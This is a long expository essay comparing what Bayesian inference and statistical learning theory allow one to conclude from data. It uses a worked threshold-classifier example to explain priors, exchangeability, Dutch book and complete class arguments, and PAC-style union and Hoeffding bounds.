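# Bayesian and statistical learning theory views of what can be concluded from data

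## The learning problem and two ways to answer it

Learning from examples means inferring a general rule from a limited number of observed cases. A doctor who knows which of several hundred patients recovered wants to predict whether the next patient will. An engineer with a few thousand emails, each marked as spam or not, wants a filter that will sort tomorrow's mail. Logic alone does not determine what either should conclude, because many rules fit the observed cases but disagree on the rest. Philosophers call this the problem of induction and usually trace it to David Hume.

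Two mathematical theories address the learning problem. In the Bayesian theory, a learner assigns degrees of belief to the candidate rules and revises them as data arrive. In statistical learning theory, which mathematicians developed from the 1960s on, a learner picks one rule from a fixed collection, and a theorem puts an upper limit on how often this method goes badly wrong. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, call them the "two main theoretical schools of machine learning".

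### Inputs, labels and errors

Both schools can work with the same description of the problem. There is a set of inputs, such as emails, and a set of labels, here 0 and 1. The true function is the actual rule that links inputs to labels. The learner does not know it and sees only a sample, a finite list of inputs with their labels. A hypothesis is a candidate function from inputs to labels. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses the learner chooses from, and the learner fixes it before seeing the data. A hypothesis fits the sample if it agrees with every label in it.

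For a small example, let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Each hypothesis is a threshold t, which labels an input 1 if the input is at least t and 0 otherwise. There are 101 hypotheses, ranging from t = 1, which labels every input 1, to t = 101, which labels every input 0. The learner sees fifty labelled draws, in which the largest input labelled 0 is 40 and the smallest labelled 1 is 44. A threshold of 40 or less would label the input 40 as 1, and a threshold of 45 or more would label the input 44 as 0, so only t = 41, 42, 43 and 44 fit. These four thresholds label 97 of the 100 inputs identically and differ only on 41, 42 and 43, none of which appeared in the sample.

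The training error of a hypothesis is the share of the observed examples that it gets wrong. The learner can count these mistakes, and for these four thresholds there are none. The learner cares more about the risk, which is the probability that the hypothesis gets a fresh example from the same source wrong. The learner can't calculate the risk from the sample, because it depends on the true function and on how often each input comes up. If the true threshold is 42 and the learner chooses 44, it will err only on 42 and 43. If all hundred inputs are equally likely, the risk is 2%. If 42 and 43 together make up 30% of all cases, the risk is 30%, but a sample of fifty would then miss both numbers only about twice in a hundred million tries. Learning theorists base their guarantees on the fact that a hypothesis with a high risk seldom gets through a large sample without a mistake.

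The sample and the fresh examples must come from the same source for any of this to work. The standard assumption is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same unknown probability distribution over inputs and labels. The standard setting of statistical learning theory assumes nothing further about that distribution, so the theory depends heavily on the i.i.d. condition. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call this condition "a rather strong assumption". They consider it safe for a collection of handwritten digits from many different writers. It fails badly in drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive and chemists test only compounds they have carefully selected. The threshold learner would have the same problem if someone had picked the fifty inputs by hand and avoided the low forties. Fresh cases might then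 often fall on 41, 42 and 43, and fifty correct answers elsewhere would be weak evidence about the risk.

The labels in the example are free of noise, but real labels often are not. People who mark emails as spam make mistakes. Sometimes the input also does not determine the label. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, anyone who guesses sex from height will be wrong about at least 40% of people of that height. When labels are noisy, "the true function" means the function that makes the best possible prediction for each input, which is the more probable label. Textbooks call this function the "Bayes classifier", a rather confusing name because it involves no Bayesian learning.

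The example is also easy because one of the 101 thresholds gets every label right. Learning theorists call this the realizable case, and they call an analysis agnostic if it doesn't assume realizability. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls realizability a very strong assumption, though one part of the field treats it as standard.

### Two answers and two meanings of probability

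In the threshold example, a Bayesian who began with equal belief in all 101 thresholds now assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four that fit the sample and 0 to the other 97. A statistical learning theorist says that, with probability at least 95% over samples of fifty, every threshold that fits the sample has a risk of at most about 15%.

These answers do not conflict, because they are about different things. The Bayesian's answer is about the threshold, given this particular sample. The theorist's answer does not mention 40 or 44 or favour 42 over 41, and it would be the same for any other sample of fifty from a source that some threshold describes perfectly. Unlike the Bayesian's answer here, it also depends on how the inputs were chosen. If someone had picked the fifty inputs by hand, the Bayesian would still give each of the four thresholds a probability of a quarter, provided that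 the choice of inputs revealed nothing about the threshold.

The difference comes from two meanings of the word "probability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) includes both among its main concepts. One is a person's degree of confidence, and the other is a physical feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined degree of belief in terms of betting. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the true threshold is 42. If 25 cents is the price at which you would either buy or sell it, your degree of belief that the threshold is 42 is 0.25. You could name any prices, but some combinations guarantee a loss. Suppose you price the tickets for 41 and 42 at 25 cents each, and a ticket that pays on "41 or 42" at only 40 cents. An opponent can sell you the two single tickets for 50 cents,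 buy the joint ticket from you for 40, and keep the 10 cents whatever the threshold is, because the payouts cancel. Prices that obey the laws of probability never expose you to a guaranteed loss of this kind. Subjective Bayesians take this argument, known as the Dutch book argument, to show that rational degrees of belief must obey those laws too.

Betting is an imperfect measure of belief. A person may refuse to bet, or may ask more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it, and a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the American statistician L. J. Savage in 1954 therefore derived degrees of belief from a person's preferences among options in general. Critics object that a person whose preferences fit a probability function might be described equally well in some other way.

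On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens. In the nineteenth century, John Venn counted only actual cases. Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach, in the twentieth, used the limit that the share would approach in an endless series of trials. The frequency interpretation has trouble with single cases. A coin tossed only once lands heads in either all or none of its tosses, whatever its bias. Von Mises accepted this and held that the phrase "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to one person, even if we know that person's health in detail.

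The true threshold is a single case of this sort. It is either 42 or not, and there is no long run of thresholds of which a quarter are 42. Someone who recognises only frequencies therefore cannot give t = 42 a probability of one quarter. They can still say how often something would happen over many samples of fifty, and the theorist's 95% is a frequency of that kind. A Bayesian can give the threshold itself a probability, but that probability depends on what the Bayesian believed before seeing the data. For example, a learner who was sure from the outset that the threshold was a multiple of seven would be certain of 42 after seeing the same fifty examples.

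In a paper for the Second Berkeley Symposium, de Finetti described "two opposite tendencies" in the field. Some people want to draw conclusions from statistical data alone and reject any talk of belief, while others think this is impossible. De Finetti was the most committed of subjectivists, but he thought the criticisms from all sides were well founded and did not contradict each other once everyone was precise about what they meant.

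### Where the two views come from

The Bayesian view is the older by two centuries. *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, by the English minister Thomas Bayes, asks how to reason from the number of times an event has happened and failed to the probability that it happens in a single trial. His friend Richard Price sent the essay to the Royal Society in 1763, after Bayes's death. The setting resembles the threshold example. A ball is equally likely to stop anywhere on a level table, and a line runs through the point where it stops. Someone then throws a second ball many times and counts how often it stops on one side of the line. From the count alone, Bayes worked out how probable it was that the line lay between any two given positions. The threshold learner has more information, because it sees where each throw lands. Bayes also defined probability through the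 value of an expectation, which is close to de Finetti's fair price.

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached a more general version in 1774 without referring to Bayes. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, writes that Laplace argued more clearly than Bayes for treating all values of the unknown quantity as equally likely at the start. Later writers called the method "inverse probability" because it reasons from effects back to causes. Early objections came around 1840, when at least six authors, apparently working independently, separated the probabilities of things from the probabilities of our beliefs about them. Venn and George Boole later attacked the practice of starting from equal probabilities. Fienberg finds that inverse probability still dominated statistical practice into the twentieth century, largely because nobody had a workable alternative. Ronald Fisher,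 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson then developed one based on frequencies.

De Finetti revived the belief interpretation in the 1930s. His main technical contribution was exchangeability, the judgement that the order in which observations arrive does not affect their probability. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, credits this idea with connecting degrees of belief to frequencies, and so with making subjectivism credible to statisticians. Savage built on de Finetti's work in the 1950s. The word "Bayesian" dates from about the same time. Fisher, who had opposed the method for decades, was one of the first to use the word in print, in 1950.

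Statistical learning theory began in the Soviet Union with a question about frequencies. Mathematicians had long known that the frequency of one event settles near its probability as trials accumulate. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, asked when this holds for a whole class of events at once, from a single sample. This matters for a learner that chooses a hypothesis after looking at the data, because the training error has to be a fair guide to the risk for whichever hypothesis it chooses. For some classes it is not. Their first example, the class of all rays on a line, is in effect the threshold learner. Rays can divide r points in only r + 1 ways, so a hundred inputs give 101 thresholds. If the class contains every open set, the number rises to 2^r, and their condition for uniform convergence fails.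 Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted these results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, came to a similar idea from computer science. He wanted to know which concepts a machine could learn without explicit programming, in a feasible number of steps, from examples whose distribution was "determined arbitrarily by nature". He asked for a procedure that "with high likelihood closely approximates" the concept, and explained both qualifications with an urn containing a vast number of marbles of ten types in unknown proportions. By his formula, about 2,900 random draws are enough, whatever the proportions, to be 99% sure that any types not yet seen make up less than 1% of the marbles in total. The qualification "with high likelihood" is needed because the draws might be unlucky, and "approximates" because they might miss a rare type. Other researchers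 later named this "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. Current textbooks, as Sterkenburg notes, combine Valiant's approach with Vapnik's and often set computing time aside.

### The hypothesis class in the place of the prior

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf end their survey by briefly comparing the Bayesian approach with statistical learning theory. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. For a subjective Bayesian, they write, learning is nothing more than revising beliefs according to the laws of probability. Such a learner generally makes no claim about how well the result will work, and does not need to. A learning theorist starts with a hypothesis class, uses the data to select one hypothesis from it, and can show that its training error and risk are close if the source of the data is well behaved.

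The remark about Bayesians needs qualifying, because the threshold learner who gives each of 41 to 44 a probability of one quarter can work out an expected error. If that learner picks 42 and considers all inputs equally likely, it gets one, none, one or two inputs wrong when the true threshold is 41, 42, 43 or 44 respectively, so it expects a risk of 1%. That is much lower than the theorist's 15%, but it is a degree of belief, and someone who rejects the prior has no reason to accept it. The subjective Bayesian does not offer a figure that holds regardless of the prior.

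According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf, the theorist's hypothesis class plays a role like the prior's, but it does not have to express anyone's beliefs. The theorist's conclusions are conditional on the class, and a poor class gives poor results. Suppose the true rule labels even numbers 1 and odd numbers 0. Every threshold then gets 49 or 50 of the hundred inputs wrong. An agnostic guarantee would still hold, but it would mean only that the learner does nearly as well as the best threshold, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The high training error would usually reveal the problem. A learner can therefore use thresholds because they are convenient, while doubting that any of them is right. A Bayesian who puts all belief on the 101 thresholds cannot do the same, because that prior already gives the even-number rule a probability of zero.

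## What a Bayesian learner assumes and may assert

A Bayesian learner needs a likelihood as well as a prior. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data the learner then observes. Bayes's rule combines the two. After data D, the posterior probability of a hypothesis h is

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D),

where P(D) is the sum of P(D | h) × P(h) over all the hypotheses. Dividing by this sum makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

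Bayes' rule follows directly from the definition of conditional probability, and nobody disputes the mathematics. Bayesians add a rule for changing one's mind, which philosophers call conditionalization. Under this rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, a statement's new probability after the evidence is in should equal its old probability given that evidence.

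### Updating in the threshold example

A learner who considers all 101 thresholds equally likely gives each a prior probability of 1/101. The labels contain no noise, so a threshold that fits the sample gives the observed labels a probability of 1, and any other threshold gives them 0. Only thresholds 41, 42, 43 and 44 fit, so P(D) is 4/101, and each of the four has a posterior probability of (1/101) / (4/101), or 1/4.

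When labels can be wrong, a threshold that disagrees with one becomes less probable but is not ruled out. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. A threshold that disagrees with k of the fifty labels then has a likelihood of 0.1^k × 0.9^(50−k), so each extra disagreement divides the likelihood by nine. If the input 44 came up once, a threshold of 45 would be a ninth as probable as a threshold of 44.

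The learner can predict a label without choosing a threshold, by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability. In the noise-free example, the input 42 has label 1 if the threshold is 41 or 42, so the learner gives that label a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, contrast this with the standard frequentist practice of estimating the unknown quantity and predicting as if the estimate were correct. Someone who estimated the threshold at 44 and predicted this way would give the input 42 the label 0 without indicating any uncertainty.

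Sometimes a learner has to commit to one threshold. If all inputs are equally likely, picking 42 or 43 gives an expected error of 0.01, while picking 41 or 44 gives 0.015.

All these figures depend on the prior. Suppose a second learner sees the same fifty examples, but its prior gives 97 times as much weight to a threshold of 41 as to any other, perhaps because a similar device had its threshold there.

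| After the same fifty examples | Equal prior | Prior favouring 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold is 41 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Threshold is 42 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Threshold is 43 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Threshold is 44 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Input 42 has label 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Both learners are certain about the 97 inputs on which the four thresholds agree. They differ on the rest only because their priors differ. Under Bayes's rule, the ratio between the posteriors of two hypotheses is the ratio between their priors multiplied by the ratio between their likelihoods. The four surviving thresholds have the same likelihood, so the learner whose prior favored 41 still considers it ninety-seven times as probable as each of the others. If one more example gave input 42 the label 0, both learners would rule out thresholds 41 and 42 and give 43 and 44 a probability of 1/2 each, so their predictions would agree.

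### What the calculation takes for granted

The prior has to cover whole functions, because the learner needs beliefs about how the labels go together as well as about each label. The learner with equal belief in all thresholds starts by giving the input 42 a probability of 42/101, or about 0.42, of having label 1. If it then learns only that 44 has label 1, it raises this to 42/44, or about 0.95. The prior creates this connection between the two inputs. With a prior that treated every label as a separate fair coin toss, the learner could see the labels of 99 inputs and would still give the last input a probability of 1/2 of having label 1.

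*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) therefore describes the prior as something the user has to supply along with the data. Without it, the outcome of the Bayesian method is undefined. In most applications the candidates are formulas that give each input a probability of having label 1, rather than fixed labelling rules like the thresholds. In logistic regression, for example, the formula takes a weighted sum of the input's features and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and the prior is a distribution over the weights.

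The likelihood is an assumption too. A learner who believes the labels are free of noise will rule out a threshold after a single mismatch, while one who allows for 10% noise will not. The prior and the likelihood together form a joint distribution, which gives a probability in advance to every combination of a threshold and a set of labels. Gelman and Shalizi (2011) use Bayesian methods but reject much of the philosophy that usually comes with them. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, they point out that the posterior makes sense only because the data and the unknown quantities have such a joint distribution. They stress that, as a consequence, the learner can never come to believe anything to which the prior gave no weight, which causes trouble if the truth lies outside the model.

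### Exchangeability in place of independence

Statistical learning theorists assume that the examples are i.i.d. A Bayesian whose own probabilities made the examples independent could not learn from them, because seeing fifty would not change the probability of the fifty-first. Fortini and Petrone explain that a Bayesian treats the examples as dependent even when nothing physical connects them, because each one carries information about the others.

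De Finetti replaced independence with exchangeability, the judgement that the order of observations does not affect their joint probability. For example, suppose someone who has seen k spam messages among n emails gives the next email a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being spam. The sequence "spam, spam, not spam" then has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and "not spam, spam, spam" has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Each email changes the forecast for the next one, but reordering the emails does not change the probability of the whole sequence.

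De Finetti proved that anyone who makes this judgement about an endless sequence of zeros and ones is reasoning as if there were a fixed but unknown rate θ. For every exchangeable assignment of probabilities there is exactly one prior π over θ such that any particular sequence of n observations with k ones has the probability

∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dπ(θ).

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence if the observations are independent and each is a one with probability θ. The integral averages this probability over the prior π, which in the spam example is uniform between 0 and 1. If a person assumes only that the order of the observations doesn't affect the probability of a sequence, they are therefore also committed to a prior, a likelihood and conditional independence. They must also be certain that the share of ones will converge to some limit.

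Fortini and Petrone illustrate the theorem with an urn of white and black balls. A person who thinks the order of the draws is uninformative assigns the same probabilities as if someone had first picked the urn's composition at random from the prior and then drawn balls with replacement. The composition is unknown, but nobody actually picked it at random. Exchangeability describes how the person uses information about the composition.

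For the threshold learner, each observation is a pair of an input and its label. A more general version of the theorem then gives a prior over distributions of such pairs. Restricting that prior to rules with a single cut-off is a further judgement that exchangeability does not support.

The sequence also has to be one that could go on forever. If someone draws both balls from an urn containing one white and one black ball, without putting the first back, the two possible orders are equally probable. The draws are therefore exchangeable, but the second colour is always the opposite of the first. No prior over θ can reproduce this, because any prior that gives white a probability of 1/2 on each draw also gives two whites in a row a probability of at least 1/4. *Unknown Quantum States*, a paper that extends de Finetti's theorem to quantum physics, uses an example of this kind to show that symmetry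 alone does not make the future resemble the past.

*Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) treats exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption as equivalent for infinite sequences, since an exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. ones. The two differ mainly in status. The theorist's i.i.d. assumption is about the source of the data and may be false without anyone knowing, whereas exchangeability is an opinion, and people can find out whether they hold it by asking themselves whether the order of the data matters. According to *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026), the main benefit of this view is that it makes visible the assumption behind each seemingly objective conclusion.

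The opinion that order is irrelevant can still be a bad one. A chemist who tests the most promising compounds first has good reason to think that order matters. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti did not regard exchangeability as a requirement of rationality, and he studied weaker forms of symmetry for cases where it seems wrong. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) credits de Finetti's theorem with solving Hume's problem of why the future should resemble the past. That seems too generous, since the theorem doesn't help anyone who does not already consider the order irrelevant. The same paper acknowledges that the choice of prior remains open.

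### What the posterior supports and what it leaves out

Given these assumptions, a Bayesian can make statements that a strict frequentist cannot. The learner with the equal prior can assert that, given these fifty examples, the threshold is 42 or 43 with probability 1/2, and the input 43 has label 1 with probability 3/4. These statements are about one particular function and one particular input, which is usually what people need to make a decision, as when a doctor wants to know how likely a particular patient is to recover.

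The learner can't also claim that it will be right with any particular frequency. The second learner is 98% sure that the input 42 has label 1, but if the true threshold is 44, it will be wrong about 42 every time that input comes up, until someone reveals the label. The 98% is sure to match a frequency only if each of many problems had its threshold drawn at random from the learner's own prior. The input 42 would then have label 1 in 98% of the problems that produced these data. Only someone who thinks that thresholds arise in this way has reason to expect that frequency.

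A 95% Bayesian interval can contain the true value in far fewer than 95% of repeated experiments. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an online essay, describes a programmer who fixes the value of a physical constant, simulates many experiments and calculates a 95% interval from each. Only about 1% of the intervals contain the value. An engineer would suspect a bug, but the intervals might still be correctly calculated, because the programmer kept the value fixed, whereas the usual test of Bayesian code draws a new value from the prior for every simulation.

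The learner's expectation that its probabilities will match the frequencies doesn't help either, because every Bayesian learner has it. The statistician Philip Dawid examined this expectation in 1982 under the name "the well-calibrated Bayesian". In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) describe such a forecaster as finding nothing to correct when judged by the forecaster's own probabilities. Both threshold learners have this expectation, but they disagree about how often the input 42 has label 1, so they can't both be right.

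### Arguments for being a Bayesian

Bayesians have three well-known arguments for reasoning from the posterior, even though it does not guarantee success. The Dutch book argument is based on betting, Savage's on preferences, and Abraham Wald's on expected losses.

A person whose prices for bets break the laws of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. This is a reason to obey those laws only if obeying them prevents this. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved separately in 1955 that if a person's prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

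That result covers beliefs at a single time. The philosopher David Lewis devised a separate argument for conditionalization, which also works in the threshold example. The first learner gives the threshold 41 a probability of 1/4. Since the input 42 has label 1 in two of the four remaining cases, the rule requires the learner to raise this to 1/2 on seeing that label. Suppose it plans to raise it only to 0.4. An opponent who knows the plan sells the learner three tickets at prices the learner considers fair:

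- for 25 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the threshold is 41
- for 25 cents, a ticket that pays 50 cents if the input 42 has label 0
- for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the input 42 has label 1

The learner has paid 55 cents. If the label is 0, only the second ticket pays, and the learner gets back 50 cents. If the label is 1, the third ticket pays 10 cents, and the opponent buys the first ticket for 40 cents, which the learner now considers a fair price. The learner again gets back 50 cents, so it loses 5 cents in either case.

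The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects many objections. One is that a person may never meet a clever opponent. The philosopher Alan Hájek also noted that prices which allow a sure loss allow a sure gain if the bets go the other way, which he called the "Czech Book". His remedy is to assume that people accept better-than-fair bets as well as fair ones. A common response to all these objections is to treat the loss as a symptom of inconsistent beliefs, whether or not any money changes hands. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, develops a version of this idea that supports the laws of probability but leaves open whether it also supports conditionalization.

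Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected benefit under a single probability distribution. One condition is that the person can rank any two options. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that a choice between two options should not depend on cases in which both have the same result. The conditions are demanding, since few people could rank every conceivable option. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that Savage meant them to apply beyond "small worlds", simplified problems in which one can list all the possibilities. Unlike the threshold example, most scientific research is not a small world.

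Wald's argument should interest even people who accept only frequencies as probabilities. It uses a procedure's expected loss, which is its average loss over repeated samples if a given hypothesis is true. One procedure dominates another if its expected loss is no higher under any hypothesis and lower under at least one. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it. Wald's complete class theorem, in its simplest form, is that every admissible procedure is best under some prior.

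Polson and Zantedeschi give a proof for a finite number of hypotheses. With two hypotheses, each procedure is a point on a graph whose axes are its expected losses under the first and the second. Choosing between two procedures by a weighted coin toss can give any point on the line between them, so the points form a convex region. An admissible procedure lies on the region's lower-left edge, where a straight line can touch the region and leave all of it on one side. The slope of that line fixes two weights, neither of them negative, which form a prior when rescaled to add up to 1. The procedure has the lowest average loss under this prior.

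The theorem can help find real faults in a forecasting method. Suppose a forecaster uses the fraction of past emails that were spam as the probability that the next one is spam, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. After three emails without spam, the forecaster gives spam a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite if the fourth email is spam. A Bayesian with one common prior would give spam a probability of (0 + 1/2)/(3 + 1), or 1/8, so the loss would be finite. Polson and Zantedeschi show that the Bayesian forecast dominates the first forecaster's for every sample size and every spam rate strictly between 0 and 1.

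According to *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021), the result needs strong mathematical conditions when the number of hypotheses is infinite, and without them some admissible procedures are not Bayesian. The paper restores the connection by allowing priors with infinitely small weights. It also calls admissibility an "admittedly weak" criterion. In the threshold example, even a learner who ignores the data and always answers 42 is admissible if labels have a 10% chance of being wrong. This learner has no loss when the true threshold is 42, while any other procedure would sometimes give a different answer, because noise can produce any set of labels. The learner is also Bayesian, with a prior that puts all its weight on 42. Without noise, it is still Bayesian but no longer admissible, since it would do better to choose the threshold nearest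 to 42 that fits the sample.

### Whether coherence is enough

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt bases an objection on this weakness in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. He compares the Dutch book argument to telling a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars to check first that no subset of the trades loses money. The trader has more important things to do, and Steinhardt would likewise rather match reality than be internally consistent. He also objects that the complete class theorem identifies only local optima, meaning procedures that nobody can improve for one possible truth without making them worse for another, and that many of these are terrible. He would prefer a slightly dominated procedure that is close to the best available to an undominated one that is far from it. He argues that frequentists offer more help in finding a good procedure,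 for instance by choosing the one whose worst-case loss is smallest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, replied in the comments that Steinhardt had mistaken the purpose of Bayesianism. He sees it as a background standard rather than a toolbox of algorithms, so when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation. His essay *Beautiful Probability* compares exact Bayesian reasoning to the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but real engines still obey thermodynamics. He argues that an approximate method similarly works to the extent that it comes close to the Bayesian calculation. *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* adds that no other way of updating can achieve a higher expected score than Bayesian updating.

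This answers part of Steinhardt's complaint. A standard can be correct even if people can't meet it exactly, and even if checking for Dutch books isn't worth a trader's time. Yudkowsky argues that a method that produces a Dutch book must be giving some wrong answers, even with good prior knowledge and unlimited computing power.

But the main objection remains. The "expected score" in Yudkowsky's law is calculated from the learner's own prior. Both threshold learners update perfectly by this standard, yet one gives the input 42 a probability of 0.50 and the other gives it 0.98. If the threshold is 44, the first has the better forecast, but this standard gives no reason to fault the second. Yudkowsky could say that the second learner's prior misrepresented what it knew. That may be true, but none of the three arguments provides a way to judge priors. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) bases its case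 for Bayesian inference on admissibility and exchangeability together, but this doesn't provide one either, since exchangeability guarantees only that some prior exists. In the exchange, Yudkowsky said that he understood the complete class theorem least of the results he relied on. He would have found the objection forceful if Steinhardt had shown that the superior Bayesian procedure wins only unfairly, like a plan to buy the winning lottery ticket.

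### Three readings of the prior

The meaning of a posterior probability therefore depends on where the prior came from. For a subjective Bayesian, the prior states what a person believes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that this makes the Bayesian method optimal from the learner's own point of view. Someone who really holds the beliefs in the prior must also believe that no other method will do better. On this view, the second learner's 0.98 is a sincere report of belief.

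*The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) sorts Bayesians by the rules they think a person's degrees of belief should follow. Radical subjectivists require only that degrees of belief have precise values and obey the laws of probability. Moderates add that anyone who knows the physical chance of an event should adopt it as their degree of belief in that event. Objective Bayesians accept all these rules and also require equal probabilities for possibilities when the evidence favours none over the others.

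An objective Bayesian would thus say that 0.50 is the right answer for the input 42, at least for people who know only the sample and that some threshold is correct. But there is often more than one way to be indifferent. Suppose the inputs are squares with sides of up to 100 centimetres, and the threshold may lie anywhere in that range. Treating all side lengths equally gives a probability of 1/2 that the threshold is below 50 centimetres, while treating all areas equally gives 1/4, although the squares are the same. The physicist E. T. Jaynes and others have looked for principles that would single out one correct prior in each situation. Gelman and Shalizi call the record of this project "uninspiring".

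According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, most practitioners take a pragmatic view. They assume that the Bayesian model contains the truth, but they choose the prior for other reasons, such as easy computation or good worst-case performance. In logistic regression, for example, they commonly use a normal distribution centred on zero as the prior for each weight. The resulting posterior does not express anyone's beliefs, so these users can't defend it as optimal given what they believe. They rely instead on theorems about how well the method performs no matter which distribution in the model is true. These are claims about frequencies, much like those of statistical learning theory.

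Gelman and Shalizi do not assume that the model is true. They argue that most statisticians are sure their models are false, so a prior that gives the model a total probability of 1 cannot describe what those statisticians believe. Gelman and Shalizi instead treat the prior as a way to make estimates less sensitive to accidents of the sample, and as one more assumption to test. The user tests the fitted model by simulating new data from it and looking for systematic differences from the real data. The available data limit what this check can detect. In the threshold example, both learners' fitted predictions match all fifty labels, so the check could not reveal which prior was better without an example at 41, 42 or 43.

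## What a guarantee over a hypothesis class assumes and asserts

The learning theorist's figure of 15% in the threshold example comes from a short calculation that needs no prior. The figure depends on the sizes of the sample and the hypothesis class, but not on which function is true.

### Hypotheses that fit the sample

A single hypothesis with a risk above ε gets each example right with a probability below 1 − ε. Because the examples are independent, it gets all n right with a probability below (1 − ε)^n. For instance, a hypothesis with a risk above 15.2% gets all fifty examples in a sample right with a probability below 1 in 3,800.

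The learner chooses from many hypotheses, and any of them might get lucky. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule that mathematicians call the union bound. If the class H contains |H| hypotheses, the probability that some hypothesis with a risk above ε fits the sample is therefore at most |H| × (1 − ε)^n, which is in turn at most |H| × e^(−εn). Setting this last expression equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over samples, every hypothesis that fits has a risk of at most

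(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For 101 thresholds, fifty examples and δ = 0.05, this is (4.615 + 2.996)/50, or 0.152.

The limit depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as hypotheses are added. Doubling the number of hypotheses raises the limit by 1.4 percentage points, and a class of a million hypotheses gives a limit of 34%. But a class that contains all 2^100 ways of labelling the hundred inputs gives 145%, which is vacuous because no risk exceeds 100%.

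A learner with such a class can do badly. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, imagines predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. There are 2n students, and the learner sees n random draws. The class contains every possible rule, so some rule always fits the sample. But at least half of the students are missing from the sample, and the learner can only guess about them, so its expected risk is at least 1/4.

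The derivation does not require the true function to be a threshold. Assuming that it is one (realizability) only ensures that some threshold will fit the examples. If the true rule is again that even numbers have label 1, and all inputs are equally likely, the guarantee still holds, but there will almost certainly be no threshold for it to apply to, because the probability that any threshold fits fifty examples is less than one in a trillion.

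The limit of 15% is also higher than it needs to be. The union bound adds up the probabilities as if no sample could mislead us about two thresholds at once, but neighbouring thresholds make almost the same mistakes. Suppose the true threshold is 42. A higher threshold errs on the inputs from 42 up to just below itself, so it fits the sample only if no draw fell in that range. If any threshold above 42 with a risk above ε fits the sample, then the lowest such threshold fits it too, because its range lies inside the other's. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n, and the same holds for the thresholds below 42. The total is 2(1 − ε)^n instead of 101(1 − ε)^n, which lowers the limit from 15.2% to 7.4%. The number of hypotheses in a class can thus be a poor measure of how likely a bad one is to fit the sample by chance.

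### Hypotheses that make some mistakes

When labels are noisy or the class is wrong, usually no hypothesis fits, so the learner has to compare training errors and needs to know how far a training error can be from the risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a single hypothesis's training error on n examples differs from its risk by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With fifty examples, the two are within 0.192 of each other in at least 95% of samples.

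This holds only for a hypothesis picked without looking at the sample. Seldin compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition after watching each candidate shoot once. Any one poor archer will probably miss, but if there are enough of them, one will probably hit the bullseye and be chosen. In the same way, the hypothesis with the lowest training error may have done well by luck.

Applying the union bound again shows that, in a class of |H| hypotheses, the probability that any hypothesis has a training error ε or more away from its risk is at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). With the 101 thresholds and fifty examples, every training error is within 0.288 of the corresponding risk in at least 95% of samples. Learning theorists call this property uniform convergence. A class has it if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size beyond which the probability that every hypothesis has a training error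 within ε of its risk is at least 1 − δ. The same sample size must work for every distribution the data might come from. Sterkenburg borrows the phrase "what you see is what you get" for samples in which all the training errors are this close to the risks.

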